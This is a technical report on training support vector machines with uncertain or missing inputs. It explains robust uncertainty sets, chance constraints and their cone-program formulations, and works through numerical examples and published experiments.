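# Support vector machines for uncertain data: robust sets, chance constraints and the minimax probability machine

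## Classification when the inputs are inexact

A support vector machine (SVM) learns a rule for sorting objects into two classes from labelled examples. Each object is a list of numbers, called its features. In the basic form of the method, the rule is a flat boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. The version in common use, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1995, treats the features of the training examples as exact. From about 2001, researchers in robust optimization, which looks for decisions that hold up when the data are uncertain, began to train SVMs and related classifiers without that assumption.

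Inexact inputs are common. Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, mention call-routing systems that classify sentences after a speech recognizer has got some of the words wrong, and image classifiers whose features come from earlier processing that can make errors. Many such systems also estimate how reliable each output is, but standard training does not use these estimates. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, add records with missing or censored values, as well as accurately measured inputs that can vary without changing the label. For example, a handwritten digit keeps its label when it is shifted or slanted a little, so one image represents a whole family of inputs. All of this work assumes that only the inputs are uncertain, not the labels.

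### How the recorded value misleads

Suppose a laboratory measures two features of each sample. The second measurement is accurate, but the first can be off by up to 1.5 units in either direction. The training data are one sample of class +1 recorded at (2, 1) and one of class −1 recorded at (0, 0). An SVM trained on these records has the boundary 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 1, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them. The records differ more in the first feature, so the boundary depends mostly on the less accurate measurement. The samples could actually be at (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0), where the left-hand side equals 0.8 and 1.2, which puts both on the wrong side. The line x₂ = 0.5 separates the two samples wherever they lie within the stated error, but it is closer to the recorded points, so training on the records alone does not produce it.

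A missing value raises the same difficulty. Suppose that within a class two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6, and that a record gives 2 for the first feature and nothing for the second. If the features are jointly normal, the second has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The usual practice, imputation, enters 1.2 as though it had been measured. Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola point out in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* that this discards the variance. They deleted half the features from some of the records in three public data sets and compared imputation with a method that keeps the variance. The second method's advantage was marginal when half the records were affected and large when 90% were, but this was on a worst-case measure of error, which is the kind of error the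 method aims to reduce.

It is reasonable to argue that input noise needs no separate treatment if future inputs will carry the same noise as the training inputs, because a classifier trained on noisy data has then learned from the right distribution. Bi and Zhang raise this argument but call it non-rigorous. In their simulations with two features and a linear target, a standard SVM trained on 20 noisy points misclassified 8.9% of test points, against 6.1% for a variant that took the noise into account. With 150 training points, the figures were 2.1% and 1.6%. The test points were clean, however, so these simulations do not test the argument, which assumes noisy future inputs. Their experiment on handwritten digits, with each digit rotated at random by up to 8 degrees, is closer to that case. Accounting for the noise there reduced the error from 18.91% to 16.10% with 500 training digits.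 The argument is probably strongest when data are plentiful and every record is about equally noisy. It is weak when some records are much noisier than others, because standard training treats a rough guess the same as a careful measurement.

### The soft-margin SVM

Write xᵢ for the recorded features of training point i and yᵢ for its class, +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b and outputs its sign. Here w is a vector of weights, one for each feature, and b is a constant that shifts the boundary without turning it. The soft-margin SVM finds w and b by solving

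minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The margin is the strip between the lines where the score is −1 and +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so a small ‖w‖ means a wide strip. The constraints require each training point to lie on its own side of the strip, and the slack ξᵢ is the amount by which point i falls short. A slack between 0 and 1 means the point is inside the strip but still on the correct side of the boundary, while a slack above 1 means the point is misclassified. The sum of the slacks is therefore an upper bound on the number of training errors. The constant C weights slack against width, so a large C gives fewer violations but a narrower margin. Shivaswamy and colleagues also use a form that replaces the first term of the objective with the limit ‖w‖ ≤ W. The two forms have the same solution when C and W are suitably matched.

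In the laboratory example, the solution is w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = −1, provided C is not too small. The records score +1 and −1, no slack is needed, and the margin is 2.24 wide, the full distance between the two points. If the second sample's true position is (1.5, 0), its score is +0.2, where the constraint requires −1 or less. Its true slack is then 1.2, although it was zero in the training problem.

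El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, interprets the SVM in a way that explains what happened. Suppose every training point is surrounded by a sphere of the same radius, and the spheres grow for as long as some hyperplane still separates the two classes. The last separating hyperplane is the SVM's, at least when the data are separable and no slack is needed. The plain SVM therefore already protects against input error, under the assumption that the error is the same for every point and in every direction. In the example, the spheres reach a radius of 1.12, but the actual error is up to 1.5 in one direction and zero in the other, so a sphere describes it poorly.

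### Describing the error by a set

The remedy is to replace the sphere with something truer. An uncertainty set is the set of values that the true input behind a training record may take; for the sample recorded at (2, 1) it is the segment from (0.5, 1) to (3.5, 1). The robust counterpart is the training problem in which each constraint must hold for every point of its uncertainty set:

yᵢ(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for all x in the set Uᵢ.

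For the two samples, an error of up to 1.5 in the first feature can lower yᵢ(w·x + b) by up to 1.5|w₁|. Without slack, the constraints become 2w₁ + w₂ + b − 1.5|w₁| ≥ 1 and −b − 1.5|w₁| ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2w₁ + w₂ − 3|w₁| ≥ 2, where any nonzero w₁ lowers the left side. The shortest w that satisfies this is (0, 2), with b = −1. The boundary is therefore x₂ = 0.5, the same line we would get from the second feature alone. The margin is 1, compared with 2.24 when the errors are ignored.

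That calculation worked because the worst case had a formula. As written, a robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, one for each point of each set. Because the score is linear, checking the corners is enough for a set that has them, but a box in 34 dimensions, the number of features in one of the data sets that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, has about 17 billion corners. The dual norm of w reduces these to one constraint per set, because it gives the largest change in w·x when x moves within a unit ball. For w = (3, −4), the largest change is 5 if the ball is Euclidean (ℓ2), 7 if each feature may move by up to 1 independently (ℓ∞), and 4 if the movements may total at most 1 (ℓ1). A ball of radius r multiplies these figures by r, so a box of radius 0.1 can shift the score by up to 0.7.

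When uncertainty in the inputs adds a Euclidean norm to each margin constraint, the training problem becomes a second-order cone program (SOCP), a convex problem with constraints of the form "a Euclidean norm is at most a linear expression". For example, if a positive sample recorded at (2, 1) may lie anywhere within 0.5 of that point, its constraint is 0.5‖w‖ ≤ 2w₁ + w₂ + b − 1 + ξ, which has that form. Interior-point solvers handle such problems in polynomial time, and most of the methods that follow were designed to produce an SOCP.

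Bi and Zhang let the training procedure move each point to the most favourable place in its uncertainty set, whereas the robust counterpart uses the least favourable. When the set is a Euclidean ball of radius r, their constraint is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and the robust constraint is the same except that r‖w‖ is subtracted. They aimed to recover the classifier that clean data would have produced. A very uncertain point has little influence on the boundary under their rule but a great deal under the robust one. Wang and Pardalos (2015), in *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties*, note that the favourable version cannot guarantee good performance over the whole set.

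### Describing it by a distribution

Often the error has no hard limit, but there is some knowledge of how it spreads. A covariance matrix Σ describes this spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the error in each feature, and its other entries measure how the errors in different features vary together. For the record with the missing value, Σ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.64 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, because the first feature is exact. The standard deviation of the score is √(wᵀΣw), which is 0.8|w₂| for this record.

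A chance constraint asks that a condition hold with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the error tolerance. For training point i it reads

Pr{yᵢ(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ} ≥ 1 − η,

and with η = 0.05 the true input must satisfy its margin constraint with a probability of at least 95%. The probability depends on the distribution of x. One may assume a particular one, usually the normal, or assume only a mean and a covariance and require the constraint for every distribution that has them. The collection of distributions over which a guarantee must hold is an ambiguity set.

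A chance constraint based on a mean and covariance leads to the same kind of SOCP as an uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, observed that engineers who want a random quantity to stay positive typically require its mean to exceed some multiple of its standard deviation, as in the three-sigma rule. For a linear constraint, this is exactly the robust counterpart over an ellipsoid centred on the mean, with its shape given by Σ and its size by the multiplier, γ. With γ = 2, the ellipsoid for the incomplete record is a segment on which the missing feature runs from −0.4 to 2.8. The choice of η and of the distributional assumption affects only γ.

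Robust sets and chance constraints give different guarantees. With a robust set, if the slack of a training point is below 1, the classifier is right about every value in that point's set, but there is no guarantee for values outside it. *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, by Nemirovski, states this limit as one of the assumptions of the approach. The approach needs no probability model, but someone has to decide where the set ends. With a chance constraint, the guarantee is a frequency, and it is only as good as the mean and covariance behind it, which usually come from the same imperfect data. Assuming normality as well allows a smaller γ and a less cautious boundary, but the stated probability may be wrong if the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution.

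The robust-set and chance-constraint guarantees both concern the true values behind the training records. They do not address how the classifier performs on new inputs, and neither was designed for an adversary who alters inputs after training. The minimax probability machine directly addresses performance on new inputs by bounding the error rate of each class.

### Origins

Chance constraints are the older idea; Nemirovski traces them to Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in 1958. An early version of the set-based approach appeared in A. L. Soyster's 1973 note on linear programs, in which every uncertain coefficient took its worst value at once. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed the general theory in the late 1990s, as did Laurent El Ghaoui, independently, with Hervé Lebret and François Oustry. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski considered Soyster's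 case extremely conservative and preferred ellipsoids, which can express that coefficients are seldom all at their worst together. In 1998 they had engineering problems in mind, and their leading example was a cantilever built of thin bars and optimized for a single load. A stray force one tenth the size of that load made the structure's compliance, or how far it gives way, more than 3,000 times larger. A design computed from the robust counterpart performed about a quarter of one per cent worse under the intended load and was almost unaffected by stray forces. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later examined 90 linear programs from a public test collection and reported in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000) that the robust solutions again lost next to nothing in optimality. Whether robust classifiers lose as little has to be tested empirically,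 since protection removed more than half the margin in the two-sample example.

El Ghaoui also helped bring the method into machine learning. The minimax probability machine appeared at a conference in 2001, and *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) gave the full account. *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors* (Trafalis and Alwazzi, 2003) studied SVMs under bounded perturbations of the inputs. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis wrote a technical report on interval data the same year. The chance-constrained SVM for missing data followed in 2004.

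### Notation

These papers share most of their mathematics but very little notation. From here on, this report uses the symbols in the second column below.

| Quantity | Symbol | Shivaswamy and colleagues | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | El Ghaoui | Bi and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | η | κ, later 1 − κ | 1 − κ | ε | – |
| Ellipsoid multiplier | γ | γ | γ | κ | – |
| Covariance matrix of an input | Σ | Σ | Σ | Γ | – |
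| Radius of a ball or box | r | – | – | ρ | δ |
| Upper limit on ‖w‖ | W | W | W | – | γ |

The double entry in the first row can lead to a large error. Shivaswamy and colleagues introduce their chance constraint with a required probability of 1 − κ, but their formula for the multiplier, γ = √(κ/(1 − κ)), is correct only if κ is itself the required probability. A reader who wants 95% and therefore substitutes κ = 0.05 into the formula gets a multiplier of 0.23 instead of 4.36.

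## Training against every point in a box, ball or ellipsoid

A robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, but for any given w and b, we only need to check the point in each uncertainty set where yᵢ(w·x + b) is lowest. If the constraint holds there, it holds throughout the set. For balls, boxes and ellipsoids, this lowest value has a short formula.

### The worst point of each set

Write the true input as xᵢ + δ, where xᵢ is the recorded value and δ is the error, and suppose that ‖δ‖ ≤ r in some norm. The robust constraint is then

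yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + yᵢ(w·δ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Only the second term depends on δ. By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w, so the term never falls below −r times that dual norm. Wang and Pardalos substitute this bound into the constraint. The new constraint guarantees that the original holds for every error in the ball, and it is no stricter than necessary because some error in each kind of ball reaches the bound.

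Take a point of class +1. In a Euclidean ball, the worst error is a step of length r in the direction of −w, which lowers the score by r‖w‖₂. In a box, every feature moves by r against the sign of its weight, and the score drops by r‖w‖₁. In an ℓ1 ball, the whole error goes into the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value, and the drop is r‖w‖∞. For class −1 the directions reverse and the amounts stay the same. If D(w) stands for the largest drop, the robust constraint becomes

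yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − D(w) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

An ellipsoid with centre x̄, shape Σ and multiplier γ contains the points x for which (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ γ². Shivaswamy and colleagues find its worst point by turning the ellipsoid into a ball. Every point in it has the form x̄ + Σ^½v, where Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and v is a vector with ‖v‖₂ ≤ γ. Moving from x̄ to this point changes the score by (Σ^½w)·v. This is the Euclidean case with Σ^½w in place of w, so D(w) = γ‖Σ^½w‖₂ = γ√(wᵀΣw). For class +1 the worst point is x̄ − γΣw/√(wᵀΣw). If a feature is exact, Σ has no inverse and the inequality can't be used, but the form x̄ + Σ^½v still works, so a record with one missing value needs no special treatment. Σ and γ may come from a probability model, but the derivation doesn't require one.

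At the solution, the slack of each training point is as small as its constraint allows:

ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + D(w)).

The worst points depend on w, so they can't be computed in advance and used as training data. But Shivaswamy and colleagues show from the optimality conditions that the trained robust solution has the same form as an ordinary SVM's, with a point from each ellipsoid replacing the recorded one.

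### One point and four sets

Suppose the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −10, and a sample of class +1 is recorded as (3, 1). Its score is 9 + 4 − 10 = 3, above the required 1. The norms of w are 5 (ℓ2), 7 (ℓ1) and 4 (ℓ∞). The table gives the worst case for three balls with r = 0.5, and for an ellipsoid with γ = 1 and variances of 0.25 and 0.01 in the two features.

| Uncertainty set | Drop in score | Worst point | Worst score | Slack |
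|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| ℓ2 ball | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | (2.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Box (ℓ∞ ball) | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ℓ1 ball | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | (3, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid | √(9 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.01) ≈ 1.55 | (2.52, 0.97) | 1.45 | 0 |

With the ℓ2 ball, the classifier classifies every possible value of the sample correctly, but some values lie inside the margin. With the box, it misclassifies one corner. The ℓ1 ball just touches the edge of the margin, so it needs no slack. The ellipsoid reaches 0.5 along the first feature, as far as the balls do, but only 0.1 along the second, where the classifier has its larger weight. Swapping the two variances increases the drop to 2.02, so the sample needs a slack of about 0.02.

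A box that encloses the ellipsoid has half-widths of 0.5 and 0.1, and it lowers the score by 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.9 instead of 1.55, because both features can take their worst values together in a box. This matters little in two dimensions, but with n features of equal weight, a box of half-width r lowers the score √n times as much as a Euclidean ball of radius r. With 10,000 features the factor is 100, so a half-width that looks small for one feature can leave no usable margin.

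These slacks are for a fixed classifier. In training, the solver can also rotate the boundary or change the length of w, and it will do so if that gives a lower objective value than keeping these slacks.

### Linear, quadratic or cone program

D(w) is convex in every case above and is subtracted from the larger side of the constraint inequality, so the training problem is convex. The kind of solver needed depends on both the objective and the uncertainty set.

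For a box, one extra variable tⱼ per feature, with tⱼ ≥ wⱼ and tⱼ ≥ −wⱼ, can replace the absolute values in ‖w‖₁. Each robust constraint then subtracts r(t₁ + … + tₙ) and is linear. All training points share these variables, so with 34 features, 34 variables and 68 inequalities replace separate constraints for the 17 billion corners of each box. An ℓ1 ball needs only one extra variable, which must be at least as large as every |wⱼ|. Euclidean balls and ellipsoids have curved surfaces, and their constraints remain second-order cone constraints whatever the objective.

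| Uncertainty set | Objective ½‖w‖₂² + CΣξᵢ | Objective ‖w‖₁ + CΣξᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| None, box, ℓ1 ball or polyhedron | Quadratic program | Linear program |
| ℓ2 ball or ellipsoid | SOCP | SOCP |

Replacing ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖∞ in the last column also gives linear programs for the sets with flat sides. A limit ‖w‖₂ ≤ W on the weights is a cone constraint, so it makes every row an SOCP. Some papers correctly describe the box version with a quadratic objective as an SOCP too, since convex quadratic programs are a special case of SOCPs. However, a quadratic programming solver can exploit the simpler structure.

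### Polyhedra and sets without a formula

Sometimes the possible inputs are a handful of known alternatives, such as several shifted copies of one handwritten digit. Their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, is a polyhedron whose vertices come from the list. The score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the vertex scores, so it cannot be lower than the lowest vertex score. Shivaswamy and colleagues therefore note that imposing the ordinary margin constraint at each vertex is enough, and all the constraints for one training point share its slack. Suppose the sample in the example could lie anywhere in the triangle with vertices (3, 1), (2.5, 1) and (3, 0.4). The scores at the vertices are 3, 1.5 and 0.6, so the slack is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

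Listing vertices is hopeless for a polyhedron with many of them, such as a box in 34 dimensions. But a polyhedron can also be described by inequalities, Ax ≤ c, one row for each flat side. Finding its worst point is a linear program, and by duality the worst score meets the margin requirement exactly when there are multipliers z ≥ 0 that satisfy

Aᵀz = −yᵢw and c·z − yᵢb ≤ −1 + ξᵢ.

Wang and Pardalos derive these conditions for general polyhedra, with the box as a special case. The solver optimizes over z, w and b together, so it never has to find the worst point. In the example, the box is defined by x₁ ≤ 3.5, x₂ ≤ 1.5, −x₁ ≤ −2.5 and −x₂ ≤ −0.5. The multipliers (0, 0, 3, 4) satisfy the equation and give c·z = −9.5. The inequality becomes −9.5 + 10 ≤ −1 + ξ, so the slack is 1.5, the same value the dual norm gave.

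Other shapes take more computation. If an image rotates or shifts gradually, its features trace a curve, and Graepel and Herbrich approximated such curves by polynomials. The resulting training problem is a semidefinite program, which requires certain matrices that depend on the variables to have no negative eigenvalues. Shivaswamy and colleagues say this method is practical only for tens to hundreds of observations. For sets with no convenient description, they suggest drawing points at random from each set and imposing an ordinary constraint at every one. This requires only a standard SVM solver, but the robust constraint may then fail on a small fraction of the set. Under a bound by Calafiore and Campi, a model with 34 weights needs about 4,300 draws per uncertain point to keep that fraction below 5% with 95% confidence. The required number of draws grows in proportion to the number of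 weights.

### When every point has the same set

El Ghaoui's growing spheres suggest that if every point has the same Euclidean ball, a robust SVM may not differ much from an ordinary one. Its boundary is always one that an ordinary SVM would produce with some other value of C, even when the classes overlap and slack is necessary.

To see why, suppose the robust solution has ‖w‖ = s, and consider only weight vectors of length s or less. Replacing r‖w‖ with the constant rs in every constraint makes the constraints stricter for shorter vectors but leaves them unchanged for the solution, so it remains optimal. Each constraint is then yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + rs − ξᵢ. Dividing w, b and the slacks by 1 + rs gives an ordinary SVM whose weight vector can have length at most s/(1 + rs).

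The two laboratory samples, at (2, 1) and (0, 0), illustrate the result. With a ball of radius 0.5 around each sample, the robust weights are about (1.45, 0.72). They give the same line as the ordinary SVM, but the margin shrinks from 2.24 to 1.24.

Boxes of half-width 0.5 do move the boundary. Adding the two robust constraints, with non-negative weights, gives

(2 − 1)w₁ + (1 − 1)w₂ ≥ 2.

The second feature no longer helps, because the recorded difference of 1 between the samples is no larger than their combined error. The shortest solution is w = (2, 0) with b = −2, so the boundary is x₁ = 1. A box adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to each constraint, which tends to set small weights to zero. By the same argument as for equal balls, robust training with equal boxes amounts to an ordinary SVM with an additional limit on ‖w‖₁.

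Using a single radius for all records is therefore an existing form of regularization, a penalty on large weights. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but a better test score with a single radius is weak evidence that modeling the errors helps, since tuning the penalty might have given the same improvement. Robust training can do something new when the sets differ from record to record.

### Intervals and gene expression

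El Ghaoui, Gert Lanckriet and Georges Natsoulis designed their method for data of that kind. Their 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, gives every feature of every record its own interval. If sᵢⱼ is the half-width for feature j of record i, the score of record i can drop by as much as ρ(sᵢ₁|w₁| + … + sᵢₙ|wₙ|), where ρ scales all the intervals together. Training minimizes the sum of the worst-case slacks. The report treats the loss functions of logistic regression and the minimax probability machine in the same way. Putting weight on a feature with wide intervals adds more to the worst-case loss, so the classifier will rely on that feature only if it separates the classes well in spite of the error.

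The authors probably had gene-expression data in mind. Such a record lists the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, each measured with some error, and biologists would like a rule that uses only a few genes. *Classification of a large microarray data set* (Natsoulis, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2005) describes a database that all three also worked on, which covers the effects of hundreds of drugs, toxicants and biochemical standards on gene expression. *Apparatus and method for classifying multi-dimensional biological data* (El Ghaoui and Natsoulis, 2007), a patent application assigned to Iconix Pharmaceuticals, describes linear rules that predict a biological activity or state while allowing for measurement uncertainty. It presents sparsity, the use of few features, as an advantage alongside robustness.

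In *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers* (2004), Bhattacharyya and other colleagues used the same kind of data but gave each molecular profile an ellipsoid with its own centre and covariance matrix. They also wanted to identify a small set of relevant features. An ellipsoid does not usually make weights exactly zero as a box does, so sparsity has to come from the objective, such as from ‖w‖₁. Bhattacharyya's *Robust classification of noisy data using second order cone programming approach* (2004) formulated the ellipsoidal problem for noisy data in general and recovered the ordinary soft-margin hyperplane as the special case γ = 0, where the ellipsoids shrink to points and only the usual constraints remain.

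Trafalis and Gilbert studied perturbations with a bounded norm in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006). Their theoretical work covers regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. An input error can then make a prediction worse by raising it or lowering it. The largest possible prediction error is the error on the recorded input plus the same D(w) as in classification. If a prediction is off by 0.3 and the input error can shift it by up to 0.5 either way, the worst-case error is 0.8.

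These methods treat training records as sets, but a new record may also be a set. If the boundary passes through its box, the record has no definite side. *Classification problems with imprecise data through separating hyperplanes* (2007) proposes a crisp rule and a fuzzy rule for classifying such objects, studies intervals in detail, and applies the approach to databases with missing values. Later work on training includes *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine* (Faccini, Maggioni and Potra, 2021), which formulates robust models for noisy data whose two classes overlap.

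Also in 2021, researchers tried box and ball SVMs on a much larger medical problem: deciding from movement scores whether Huntington disease had already begun. Enroll-HD, an international study of the disease, supplied 36,953 sets of scores. Both classifiers were more than 95% accurate on test data, compared with about 52% for always choosing the larger class. The ball version was slightly more accurate and the box version used fewer features, as expected from its ℓ1 penalty. But the correct answer for each patient was a clinician's judgement based on the same movement examination, so the scores should predict it well with or without robust training.

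The same researchers compared their classifiers with an ordinary SVM on three smaller public data sets, about breast tumours, printing faults and diabetes. The box version had the highest test accuracy on all three, and both robust versions outperformed the ordinary SVM while using fewer features. However, each test set had only about 110 to 150 records. Every record in a data set also had the same radius, which makes the boxes and balls equivalent to penalties on w. The robust versions had an adjustable ‖w‖₁ penalty in their objective as well, which the ordinary SVM lacked. A fair comparison would have given the ordinary SVM both penalties and tuned them. The results are therefore good evidence for the ‖w‖₁ penalty but not for modelling uncertainty.

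### The most favourable point instead of the worst

Bi and Zhang's method, total support vector classification, moves each point to the most favourable place in its ball. For point i, with a ball of radius rᵢ, this is xᵢ + yᵢrᵢw/‖w‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is on the edge of the ball and as far as possible towards the point's own class's side. Their constraint therefore adds rᵢ‖w‖, whereas the robust counterpart subtracts it.

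With w = (3, 4) and b = −10 as before, a sample of class +1 recorded at (2, 0.5) has a score of −2, so it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. An ordinary SVM would give it a slack of 3. With a ball of radius 0.5, the favourable score is +0.5 and the slack 0.5, while the robust score is −4.5 and the slack 5.5. If the radius grows to 1, the favourable slack falls to zero and the sample stops influencing the boundary, whereas the robust slack rises to 8. This explains why Wang and Pardalos object that a point can satisfy the favourable constraint even when most of its ball lies inside the margin or beyond the boundary.

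Changing the sign also destroys convexity. With a single feature, a class +1 point recorded at 0, r = 1, b = 0 and ξ = 0, the favourable constraint is |w| ≥ 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 satisfy it, because the point can move to either 1 or −1, but their average, w = 0, does not. A method that improves w step by step can therefore stop at a local optimum that is not the global one.

Bi and Zhang's main algorithm alternates between training an ordinary SVM on the current positions of the points, starting with the recorded ones, and moving each point to the favourable edge of its ball. Shivaswamy and colleagues criticize the method because it guarantees only a local optimum. They also observe that it corresponds to a chance constraint with normal errors and a required probability below one half, which makes γ negative.

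For linear classifiers, Bi and Zhang avoid this difficulty by replacing the penalty on ‖w‖ with a limit ‖w‖ ≤ W. If the limit is tight enough, the best w has ‖w‖ = W, so they can replace rᵢ‖w‖ with the constant rᵢW. The constraints that contained this term are then linear in w, b and ξᵢ, and the whole problem is convex.

Bi and Zhang justify the favourable choice statistically. They assume that a true input and its label are drawn together, and that noise is then added to the input. The principled way to fit a classifier would be to maximize the likelihood of the recorded data, averaged over the possible true inputs for each record. That average is usually intractable, so they replace it with the single most likely true input. The label helps determine which input that is, because the label is more likely if the input is on the correct side of the boundary. They concede that the average is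 preferable if the noise model is right, but argue that it need not be better if the noise levels are only guesses.

Linear regression with normal noise shows the effect most clearly. For record i, the fitting criterion is the smallest value, over all possible true inputs x′, of

(θ·x′ − yᵢ)²/2σ² + ‖xᵢ − x′‖²/2σᵢ²,

where θ is the vector of coefficients, σ is the noise level of the output and σᵢ that of the recorded input. Carrying out the minimization leaves (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)²/2(σ² + σᵢ²‖θ‖²). With σ = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 1, an exactly measured record counts fully, but one with σᵢ = 3 counts only a tenth as much. Bi and Zhang relate this criterion to total least squares, an established method for regression with noisy inputs. For classification they replace the squared error with the SVM's slack and the normal noise with a ball.

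They drew simulated training points uniformly from a square and added normal noise whose level varied from point to point. They gave especially heavy noise to a tenth of the points, all chosen from the fifth of the sample closest to the true boundary. This design suits a method that discounts noisy points, since an ordinary SVM depends most on the points near the boundary. When the true boundary was a circle, the average error on clean test points over 50 trials fell from 9.9% to 7.9% with 20 training points, from 6.7% to 4.4% with 50, and from 2.8% to 2.4% with 150. Results for a straight boundary were similar.

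Bi and Zhang's experiment on handwritten digits is less convincing than its error rates suggest. They trained a linear classifier to tell odd digits from even ones, and the error fell from 24.35% to 23.00% with 100 training digits and by nearly three percentage points with 500. But they gave every digit the same radius and treated it as a tuning parameter, with values of 1.38 and 1.43. If all the radii equal r, the convex version of their constraint is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − rW − ξᵢ. As long as rW is below 1, dividing by 1 − rW gives an ordinary SVM with the looser limit W/(1 − rW) on ‖w‖. An ordinary SVM with a larger C could therefore have drawn the same boundary. Bi and Zhang conjectured that estimating each digit's own uncertainty would improve the results further, and an experiment with such estimates would have been a better test.

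In Bi and Zhang's view, their method is meant for clean future inputs and the worst-case method for noisy ones. A laboratory with noisy old records but a new, accurate instrument therefore has a reason to prefer the favourable choice. If it will keep using the old instrument, the worst-case choice suits it better. Bi and Zhang left the question of which method works better to further research.

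## Requiring each uncertain point to be correct with high probability

A laboratory may know from repeated tests that its readings of a feature have a standard deviation of 0.5, but not know the largest possible error. A chance constraint can use the standard deviation directly. It treats the true input x behind record i as a random vector with mean x̄ᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, and requires yᵢ(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ to hold with probability at least 1 − η. The mean is usually the recorded value, or an estimate if part of the record is missing.

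Even if x has hundreds of features, this constraint involves only one random number, the signed score yᵢ(w·x + b). Its mean is mᵢ = yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) and its standard deviation is sᵢ = √(wᵀΣᵢw). The point violates its margin constraint when the signed score falls below 1 − ξᵢ. The mean lies

dᵢ = (mᵢ − 1 + ξᵢ)/sᵢ

standard deviations above that threshold, so the training problem has to make dᵢ large enough to keep the probability of a violation at or below η. How large depends on the assumed distribution.

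### Normal errors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed that x is normal. A weighted sum of jointly normal features is also normal, so the signed score falls below its threshold with probability Φ(−dᵢ), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most u. The condition Φ(−dᵢ) ≤ η is the same as dᵢ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − η). Multiplying both sides by sᵢ gives

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γ√(wᵀΣᵢw), with γ = Φ⁻¹(1 − η).

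This is also the robust constraint for an ellipsoid with centre x̄ᵢ, shape Σᵢ and multiplier γ, so the training problem is the same SOCP.

The earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −10, can be applied to the sample of class +1 recorded at (3, 1), with error variances of 0.25 and 0.01. The sample's signed score has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.55. If the errors are normal, the score is below the required 1 with probability 9.9% and below zero, on the wrong side of the boundary, with probability 2.7%. A tolerance of 10% therefore needs no slack. With a tolerance of 5%, the constraint subtracts 1.64 × 1.55 from the mean, which leaves 0.45, so the slack is 0.55.

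The chance constraint only requires 95% of the distribution to lie on one side of a hyperplane. For a normal distribution, γ = 1.64 achieves this in any number of dimensions, even though the ellipsoid with that γ contains only 74% of the distribution with two features and almost none of it with 34. Making the ellipsoid contain 95% of the distribution would take a γ of 2.45 with two features and 6.97 with 34, and the classifier would be far more cautious than the stated tolerance calls for.

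### Any distribution with the same mean and covariance

Shivaswamy and colleagues dropped the assumption of normality and required the chance constraint to hold for every distribution with mean x̄ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. This very large ambiguity set includes skewed distributions, distributions with several peaks, and distributions concentrated on a few points.

The tool for this case is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. Marshall and Olkin (1960), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities*, state it for a random variable X with mean 0 and variance σ², and any ε > 0:

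Pr{X ≥ ε} ≤ σ²/(σ² + ε²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative variable reaches some level by its mean divided by that level. For any t ≥ 0, if X is at least ε, then (X + t)² is at least (ε + t)², so the probability that X reaches ε is at most (σ² + t²)/(ε + t)². This bound is smallest at t = σ²/ε, where it equals σ²/(σ² + ε²).

For the classifier, let X be the amount by which the signed score falls short of its mean, and let ε = mᵢ − 1 + ξᵢ, the distance from the mean down to the threshold. The inequality then limits the probability of a violation to 1/(1 + dᵢ²). This is at most η when dᵢ ≥ √((1 − η)/η), so the training constraint is again

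yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γ√(wᵀΣᵢw), now with γ = √((1 − η)/η).

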